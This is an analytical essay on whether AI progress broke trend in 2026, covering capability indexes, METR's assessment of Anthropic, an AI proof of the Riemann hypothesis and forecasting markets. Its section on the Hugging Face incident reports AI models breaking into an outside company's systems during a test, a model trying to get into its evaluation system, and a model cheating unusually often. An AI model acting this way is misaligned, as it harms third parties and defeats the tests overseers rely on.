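Anthropic tested for acceleration by splitting its models' scores at a chosen earlier model, fitting a line to each part and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. According to a summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on the split. One high final score tends to produce a range that wide. Suppose an index runs 100, 102, 104, 106 and then 112. Measured between endpoints, the late slope is three times the early one if the split is at 106, but twice if it is at 104. These ratios would be the same whether the final score was an outlier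 or part of a permanent change.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days later, has more useful figures. A line fitted to Anthropic's eight leading models up to Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, equal to about five months of progress on AI Impacts' measure. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it.

Observers offered several explanations, which make different predictions about later models:

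| Explanation | Later Anthropic models | The record across all companies |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Return to the old line | No change |
| A larger model | The largest stay a fixed distance above the line | A jump in level at most |
| Catching up | Rise quickly to rivals' level, then match their pace | No change |
| A faster trend | Move further and further above the line | Bends upwards once Anthropic leads |

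*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered whether Mythos Preview had started a faster trend. Todd thought it was too early to tell but found noise, catching up and an unusually large training run more plausible explanations. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous models, which suggested to him that it was about five times as large, and a company can't make its models five times larger every two months. Opus 4.7 fits this explanation because it came out after Mythos Preview but was still close to the old trend line.

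Todd also doubted that AI assistance had already sped up Anthropic's research enough to explain the jump. Its researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, but he preferred an estimate of 1.6 times, which he thought would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Even if he was right, progress could have accelerated for some other reason.

Ramez Naam argued that Anthropic was catching up, after converting its scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare them with other companies' scores. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Naam concluded Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's own trend but not the industry's, because Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them. Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether the comparison meant much.

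The conversion put Mythos Preview at about 161. Epoch AI's trend line for record-setting reasoning models was at about 159.4 that day, so the model was well within the normal spread. Even 161 may be too high. Todd had heard that Anthropic mistakenly set the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, instead of the original. The update scores 134.3 on Epoch AI's scale. If Anthropic also set GPT-5 to 150, as Epoch AI does, it stretched a true gap of 15.7 points to 20, which would inflate every higher-scoring model's lead over GPT-5 by about a quarter.

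The choice of benchmarks also matters. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found this pattern across most generations of Claude models. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index has more coding tasks and Epoch AI's has more mathematics. Epoch AI also found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend on a separate index of cybersecurity tests. A constant strength in coding would raise all of Claude's scores on a coding-heavy index without changing their slope, so the strength would have to grow to create a false acceleration.

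An aggregate can accelerate even when none of its parts do. In Todd's example, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Over that period OpenAI grew three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share increased. A chart of record-holders can likewise steepen when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

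Later models made noise an unlikely explanation. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which shares a system card with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 set an ECI record of 162.5, about six months ahead of the path that Anthropic's public models had followed until September 2025. It was also within a point of Epoch AI's industry-wide trend line, and Anthropic described the new model's ability to do AI research as "on the expected trendline". By summer, the main remaining explanations were a larger model and Anthropic catching up with the industry, though a faster trend at Anthropic was still possible.

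### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company's unreleased models can help settle a dispute over whether a trend changed, because they add data points. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews with its staff. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

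The main measurement was again the AECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR compared the period since October 2025 with a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
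| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Two other accounts describe the baseline differently. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was working about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the past year with the year before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the same 19-month baseline as Bot Mutiny.

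The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects the scatter of the scores under one method of analysis, and it excludes 1, the value that would mean no acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

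The public models alone, Mowshowitz writes, could support the view that progress jumped with Mythos Preview and then continued at the old rate. The unreleased internal models were too far above that path, which helped to rule out this explanation from the spring. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that METR's graph also fits a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. On this reading, Anthropic is accelerating less than the headline figure implies, because the jump has already happened and won't add anything next year.

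Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check of whether the trend changed. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by 22.4 points a year until Fable 5 in June 2026, 1.7 times as fast. If the second period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5, the rate is 16.4 points a year, 1.3 times as fast as in the first period. The public data support some acceleration, but Fable 5 alone accounts for more than half of it.

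METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's figure of 1.9 could be more accurate.

Nostalgebraist offers a third interpretation. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and the frontier's pace rose with it because OpenAI then led the field. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace rose by a similar factor. If both speedups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, the later one that METR measured was the 2024 break reaching a second company. The frontier did not speed up a second time, or it would now be moving at about four times its original pace.

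This fits the straight line that Epoch AI still draws through the record-holders, but it is testable. Anthropic was below the frontier while catching up and is now often at it. If its models held the record and kept improving by 22 points a year, they would rise above the trend of 14 points a year by about 8 points a year. Epoch AI's 90% interval extends a little over 3 points above the line, so the record would exceed that interval within about five months.

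Outsiders cannot repeat the whole assessment, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers can inspect the AECI graph but must trust METR's judgement for much of the rest. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Their conclusion deserves somewhat more weight because it went against their expectations.

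METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting this separately brings AI's share below half. Whether AI's share is 40% or 80% doesn't affect whether the trend has broken, but it does affect whether we should expect the acceleration to continue.

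The exact ratio also matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, if automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The estimated ratio is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true value could be above or below 2, and Cotra's conclusion depends heavily on the redacted evidence.

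### Objections to the scales

Capability has no natural unit, so a critic can say that the acceleration is in the ruler. Suppose a model's real capability is $c$ and an index reports $f(c)$. Then

$$\frac{\text{measured pace after}}{\text{measured pace before}}=\frac{f'(c_2)}{f'(c_1)}\times\frac{\text{real pace after}}{\text{real pace before}},$$

where $f'$ is how much the index stretches capability at each level. If real capability goes 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 but the index doubles every gain above 14, the scores will be 10, 12, 14, 18, 22. The ranking is correct and the acceleration is false.

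Stretching the whole scale evenly doesn't change the ratio of 1.9, because the two values of $f'$ cancel. Anthropic's possible mistake with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would therefore have distorted the comparison with OpenAI's models much more than it distorted the ratio. To create a false break, the stretch has to change at the level models had reached when the break appeared. That could happen on one index, but it is less likely to happen at about the same date on all three of the ECI, a mathematics index and a measure in human working time. The method also doesn't always produce acceleration, since Epoch AI used nearly the same formula for WeirdML V2 and found none.

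The critic can answer that even human time has this problem, because each doubling of the time horizon may not be equally hard. A stronger objection is that "real pace" has no meaning until someone says what they want to measure. This seems right, but it mostly limits how far one can generalise. One can still claim that a trend has broken without a universal scale of intelligence, for example by claiming that the length of software task AI can complete now grows tenfold a year instead of threefold.

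The ECI and the mathematics index draw on some of the same tests, and companies tend to train for the same popular tests at the same time, so three accelerating measures amount to fewer than three independent pieces of evidence. Epoch AI's stability test removes models, not benchmarks, so it wouldn't reveal a fault in a benchmark used to score many models. Repeating the analysis with each benchmark left out in turn would help detect such a fault.

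The problem grows as models approach the maximum score on their tests. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were too easy for Mythos Preview, and METR noted that those it relied on in the autumn were increasingly saturated. On a test of 200 questions, going from 97% to 98.5% means getting three more right, but in log-odds it is as large a step as going from 2% to 4%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, that step would be worth 3.4 ECI points, or about three months of progress. A few badly written questions could shift the index that much if it had no harder tests. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update describes the relevant capabilities as rapidly improving and "getting harder to measure".

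The most serious limit is that acceleration has been shown only for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train models by trial and error. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence about Anthropic also comes from tasks with clear answers. Nobody has a comparable series for work such as choosing a research question or managing a project, so the trend in that work could have had a smaller break or none.

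WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration even though a computer can check its answers, so checkable answers may not be enough for progress to accelerate. Models may also need many attempts, tools and training on similar problems. A company deciding whether to rely on the faster trend for a particular job could check how closely the job resembles the tasks in the index, and test each new model on the company's own tasks under the same conditions.

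## Two events of 2026 that divided observers

Indexes measure AI progress across many tests, but people often judge it from single events, and two in 2026 divided observers sharply. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, during a cybersecurity test. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

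AI researchers and computer scientists had long treated both kinds of event as warning signs. In September, between the two events, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalled in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years earlier, many in his field would have said the time to panic would be when AI agents escaped containment and hacked websites, and when AI solved major mathematical problems. He complains that when people see one of these signs now, they say that of course AI can do that and name a new sign to wait for.

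Naming a sign in advance is useful because it commits people to a likelihood ratio before they know the result. But that ratio may be wrong, and the two events test it in different ways.

### What the Hugging Face models could do

The day after the disclosure, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the models' ability to carry out the hack was not surprising. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. The UK AI Security Institute had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company network, a task it estimated would take human experts several working days. Irregular, which evaluates AI models' cybersecurity skills, had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software. Several independent benchmarks gave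 similar evidence.

But Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol are far above the earlier trend on the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI says they seem to break that trend.

The trend could have broken even if the intrusion was unsurprising, because the two claims rely on data from different dates. Someone who extrapolated the cyber index in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, would have expected much weaker models by July. Someone who read the test results the day before the disclosure would already have seen the leap. If the trend broke, it broke in the spring and early summer scores, and the intrusion added little evidence. Learning that the models could carry out the intrusion would have given a reader who was already 90% sure of it only 0.15 bits of surprise.

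Two high scores from different companies are better evidence of a break than one, because a quirk in one company's training is unlikely to explain both. They still aren't enough to tell whether the level jumped or the slope changed, which makes it harder to forecast when others will have the same ability. The UK institute and Irregular placed GLM 5.2, a model with downloadable weights, between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, two models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI points out that a break in the trend makes it hard to infer from that lag when models with downloadable weights will match Mythos.

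Epoch AI's case would have been stronger if it had published a forecast before the event. It wrote afterward, when the relevant test results were easy to pick out, and it conceded that the details would have been hard to predict. The 2025 forecasts for Cybench were 20 points too low, which suggests that many people who followed AI closely would have underestimated the models' abilities.

### What the models did

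A model can be able to break into a company's systems and never try. The probability of an incident is therefore

$$P(\text{incident})=P(\text{able})\times P(\text{attempt}\mid\text{able}).$$

To use invented numbers, an observer might have put the first factor at 90% and the second at 5% for a summer of testing. The incident would then have had a probability of 4.5%, or about 4.5 bits of surprisal, with 4.3 of those bits coming from the models' behaviour.

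Epoch AI's argument covers only the first factor. There had been some signs of the behaviour too. The UK institute had described a model that tried to get into the evaluation system after accidentally being given an impossible task, and METR had found in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often. But no established series counts such incidents under a fixed definition and divides them by the number of test runs, so nobody can check whether the behaviour was on trend.

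Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that the scale of the incident surprised her, although she was one of its independent investigators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, described the investigators' findings as "exactly what has been predicted", but was still shocked. His shock is consistent with that description if people had predicted the kind of behaviour but not how far it would go, since a prediction that gives no scale can be confirmed by anything from a trivial case to a catastrophe. Their surprise is a good reason to revise one's view of how AI agents behave, but it provides hardly any evidence about how fast capabilities are growing.

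### The forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By the next day, independent mathematicians had verified it with several checking programs. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as the end of a six-month run. In May, an OpenAI model had resolved a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the motion of fluids, and in October it released hundreds of significant results at once.

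Even after all this, most people did not expect the proof so soon. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, says it came as a huge surprise to "most of us", as well as to sceptics such as the commentator Gary Marcus. The forecasts on record support him:

| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 21 forecasters | November 2025 | Solved in December 2059 |
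| Manifold, a prediction market | June 2026 | 42% that AI resolves it before 2035 |
| Metaculus, main question | July 2026 | Solved in the 2040s |
| Terence Tao, mathematician | October 2026 | AI-assisted proof perhaps in 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 2026, before the proof | 10% that another Millennium problem falls by the end of the year |
| Metaculus, main question | Mid-November 2026 | Solved in 2035 |

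The earliest of these dates comes from a side question on Metaculus, and the Manifold price comes from Coinrithm, a site that gathers prediction markets in one place. Tao made his guess after OpenAI's October release, and he had followed AI's progress in mathematics as closely as almost anyone.

These median dates give rough probabilities if we assume that the chance of a proof is the same every week. A median nine years away gives about a 0.9% chance of a proof between 20 November and 31 December, or roughly 7 bits of surprisal. A forecaster with a median three years away would have given 2.6%, or about 5 bits. Even people who expected very fast progress should therefore have found the timing surprising.

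The superforecasters gave a higher probability than either, but for a broader event, since solving any of the remaining Millennium problems would have counted. Their surprisal for that event is 3.3 bits. Superforecasters were again closer than specialists, the reverse of their record in the XPT.

### Outdated forecasts

The 2035 date was probably later than forecasters really expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls it slightly unfair to treat the Metaculus dates as real-time predictions, because many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date. He assumes the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

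Imagine that ten people forecast 2045 in July. After the October results, all ten come to expect a proof in 2028, but only some go back to the website and say so:

| Forecasters who update | Published median |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2045 |
| 4 | 2045 |
| 5 | 2036 or 2037 |
| 6 | 2028 |

The published median doesn't move until half of them have updated, and then it falls by 17 years. When exactly half have updated, the median is a date that none of the ten has ever believed. Real forecasts are more spread out, so their median moves more smoothly, but the error is in the same direction. Giving recent forecasts more weight helps only if enough people make them.

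Long-range questions are especially prone to this, because they attract few forecasters, who wait years to be scored and have little reason to return. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is about an AI solving a Millennium problem by itself and publishing the proof in a peer-reviewed journal. The median was December 2033 with 14 forecasters, December 2035 with 17 and June 2035 with 20. With so few forecasters, a handful of newcomers or revised answers can move the date by a year or two.

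A market has an advantage here because a trader who notices an outdated price can profit by correcting it. Manifold's June price, 42% for a result before 2035, was already more bullish than Metaculus's July date, even though the Manifold question required AI to be responsible for the result. But Manifold uses play money, so the incentive to correct its prices is weak.

An outdated aggregate forecast can make a trend seem to have broken when it hasn't. If the public aggregate forecast for a proof is 2035 and the proof comes in 2026, forecasters appear to have been wrong by nine years. Part of that gap exists only because some of them hadn't updated their forecasts recently, and we can't tell how much without the dates of the individual forecasts.

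### Who had warned against confidence

At a dinner on 19 November, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He replied, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), that nobody should be sure of such things any more. His reason was a partial result that AI had already proved, though he wasn't predicting a proof the next morning.

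A commenter on his blog went further and called the proof "very" predictable. The commenter had bet another reader, apparently for a penny, that it would come by the end of 2027. A public bet with a deadline is much better evidence of foresight than a claim made afterwards. But a popular blog has many confident commenters, and after any result we hear from the ones who were right.

Aaronson's nine-year-old son wasn't surprised either. Aaronson suggests that people may need to have grown up when only humans did mathematics to find the proof surprising. His son may never have learned to expect that the problem would resist AI for decades, so his lack of surprise isn't evidence that he foresaw the proof.

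In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) describes the opposite experience. The hypothesis had been unproved for as long as he had known about mathematics, and he compares its proof to waking up and finding that a familiar mountain has vanished from outside his window. The comparison shows how disorienting he found the proof but not how improbable he had thought it, since someone who had given it a 30% chance could have felt the same.

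### Did any series point to the proof?

The partial result that Aaronson mentioned is the nearest thing to a measurement of progress on the problem. The number of primes up to $n$ is close to what it would be if each whole number $x$ were prime with probability $1/\ln x$. How large the error can be depends on the zeros of a function that Bernhard Riemann studied in 1859. If every relevant zero is within a distance $\delta$ of a certain line, the error is at most about

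$$n^{1/2+\delta},$$

ignoring smaller factors. The Riemann hypothesis says that $\delta=0$. Before October 2026, nobody had proved it for any fixed $\delta$ below 1/2. The AI result established $\delta=3/8$. For $n=10^{16}$, that limits the error to about $10^{14}$, while the full hypothesis limits it to about $10^8$.

Someone who watched $\delta$ would have seen no improvement for 167 years and then a large one. That improvement was a good reason to stop being confident that the full proof was far off, but a single improvement didn't establish a trend, and $\delta$ could have stayed at 3/8 for decades.

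The general measures of mathematical ability were nearly saturated. The FrontierMath record had reached 94% by September, and the benchmark's scale doesn't measure how much harder a famous open problem is than its hardest exercises. Some mathematicians were already planning for much stronger systems. Daniel Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, describes an August workshop at OpenAI whose premise was that AI would become robustly superhuman at mathematics. The participants adopted this premise for discussion, not as a forecast, but it shows that they were familiar with the possibility.

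Then there is the historical rate at which mathematicians solve open problems. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* finds that notable conjectures survive for a roughly exponentially distributed time, with a half-life of about 100 years. The chance that a given one falls within $t$ years is then

$$1-2^{-t/100},$$

however old it is. For a period of 40 days, that comes to about 0.08%. When someone asked Claude for the chance that the Riemann hypothesis would fall within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its forecast was therefore slightly lower than one that ignored AI altogether. Claude later identified its biggest mistake as failing to consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed. Alpöge's own timeline has the work finished on 16 November, four days before he announced it.

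The historical rate clearly no longer applied by October. At a half-life of 100 years, about five of 700 unsolved conjectures should be solved in a year. OpenAI announced about 700 solutions on one day (Williams counts 706 and Häggström 722). Few of those problems were as notable as the ones AI Impacts tracked. OpenAI also chose to release the solutions together, so the date is weak evidence of when the pace changed. But no plausible correction would bring the figure down to the old rate.

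This breaks the trend in the number of problems solved, but not necessarily the trend in AI's mathematical ability, because a steadily improving system can become able to solve many problems of similar difficulty within months.

### What one famous problem can show

When AI has solved hundreds of problems, a sceptic can argue that AI companies reported whichever ones turned out to be easy for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. For example, the number theorist Andrew Sutherland said in 2024, in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet".

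Yudkowsky is right that this removes one kind of selection. A different explanation remains, which is that the problem was easier than people thought. AI finds a proof when its capability $C$ exceeds the problem's difficulty $D$, and observers are uncertain about both. If their uncertainties are independent and follow a bell curve, with spreads $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_D$, then on learning that AI succeeded they should raise $C$ and lower $D$ in the ratio

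$$\sigma_C^2:\sigma_D^2.$$

An observer who is three times as uncertain about the problem's difficulty as about the models' capability should therefore assign nine tenths of the revision to the difficulty. People who follow benchmarks know roughly how capable the models are, but nobody knew how hard the Riemann hypothesis was, so the proof should mostly change their estimate of its difficulty. Someone who had never looked at the benchmarks could reasonably learn much more about AI from the proof.

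Häggström regards the "easier than expected" explanation as mostly a way to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. He quotes Nate Soares, who concedes the explanation but says that more efficient AI algorithms may then also be easier to find than expected. That is a good reply if people misjudge the difficulty of many problems for the same reason, such as judging it by how long humans have failed to solve them. The proof would then change our forecasts for other fields even if AI's capability were exactly on trend.

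It is unclear how far the mathematical skill carries over to other tasks. Yates likens the proof to a celebrated move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, and a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* compared September's result with the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo and Deep Blue could each do only one thing. Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and Deep Blue proved him wrong. Claude is far more general than Deep Blue, but Williams thinks models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

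A single success also can't show how fast AI is improving. It shows that a model, working with an expert who chose the approach, had passed a certain level by November 2026, but not whether they passed it narrowly or easily, or how much Alpöge contributed. The hundreds of October results are better evidence about the pace of AI mathematics, and would be better still if OpenAI published how many problems its models had attempted and when they solved each one.

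### The market on P versus NP

After the proof, attention moved to P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) reported panic on social media that AI would settle the question and break the encryption that protects banking. If P equals NP, a fast enough method might break common forms of encryption, but most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP, and a proof of that would not break any encryption.

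Traders raised the price of a contract on P versus NP being resolved before 2028 from 5% to above 50% within about a week, according to the software writer Patrick McKenzie, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction.

Going from 5% to 50% means multiplying the odds by 19. Under Carlsmith's test, evidence can multiply a probability by ten only if people had given that evidence a chance of 10% or less. The change passes this test because most forecasters had given the evidence a chance that low. A ratio of 19 is not absurd either. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by November had a 20% chance in a world where AI is about to resolve P versus NP, and a 1% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 20.

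A lower ratio may be preferable. Both problems are famous, but they belong to different fields, and complexity theorists have proved that several of their standard methods cannot settle P versus NP. A proof in number theory provides little evidence about how hard P versus NP is. With a ratio of 5, a starting price of 5% should have risen only to about 21%.

Mowshowitz mainly objects to the starting price, though. He thinks it should already have been above 5%, and he has no strong opinion on the new price for 2028. If traders should have been at 15% after October, a ratio of 5 or 6 would bring them to about 50%. In that case, they moved too far in one week because they had moved too little in the weeks before, and they ended up at a reasonable number. "Overreaction" describes the size of the move fairly well, but it doesn't show that 50% is too high.

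His stronger point concerns the other dates. The market gave 16% to a resolution within the remaining 37 days of 2026, which he considers too high, while the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 seemed to him much too low. A constant weekly chance that adds up to 50% by the end of 2027 gives these figures:

| Resolved before | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% |
| 2028 | 50% |
| 2029 | 73% |
| 2030 | 86% |

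If 16% were right for the first 37 days and that pace continued, the probability for 2028 would be 85%. Traders could defend their prices by saying that a company might already have an unannounced proof, as Anthropic did for four days in November. That would raise the probability for the next few weeks, but it seems a weak reason for 16%, and it doesn't explain the low prices for 2035. Those contracts tie up traders' money for years, so their prices may be poor guides to what traders believe.

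### Patel's change of mind

A week before the Riemann announcement, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* why he had changed his mind about superintelligence. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

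Much of his case rests on the order in which models gained mathematical abilities. They couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve competition problems in 2024. They reached the Olympiad gold standard in 2025, and in 2026 they solved open Erdős problems and then Navier–Stokes, which took 88 hours. These milestones have no common unit, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of progress, but they show that he was responding to several years of results rather than to one release.

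Patel then asks why we should infer anything about AI research from mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord had argued that there is very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel largely accepts this, but replies that the systems solved a Millennium problem without that ability. He argues that new concepts matter more in mathematics than settled conjectures do, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone understands why they work. Persistent work on well-defined problems should therefore be worth more to AI companies than to mathematicians.

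Patel also cites figures from inside the companies. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during the summer. These figures measure use, which can grow faster than useful output.

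The weakest step is the comparison between proofs and experiments. A computer can check a proof conclusively, and the Riemann proof passed within a day. Testing a new training method may take a lot of computing power and give a noisy result, and a method that works on small models may fail on large ones. Limited computing power could therefore slow AI research even if models had as many good ideas as Patel expects.

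Patel's change of mind is still better evidence than most. He had been a prominent sceptic on one point. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) recalls spending a year and a half arguing that models' lack of basic learning abilities limits their usefulness at work. He still holds that view of current models. He gives his old forecast, his new one and the reasons for the difference, so a reader who rejects the step from mathematics to AI research can see how much of the argument is left. His forecast also moved only from some time in the early or middle 2030s to 2030.

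Others who saw the same results drew different conclusions. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published a week after the Riemann proof, records a conversation between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, yet he expects that within a year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry at roughly human speed.
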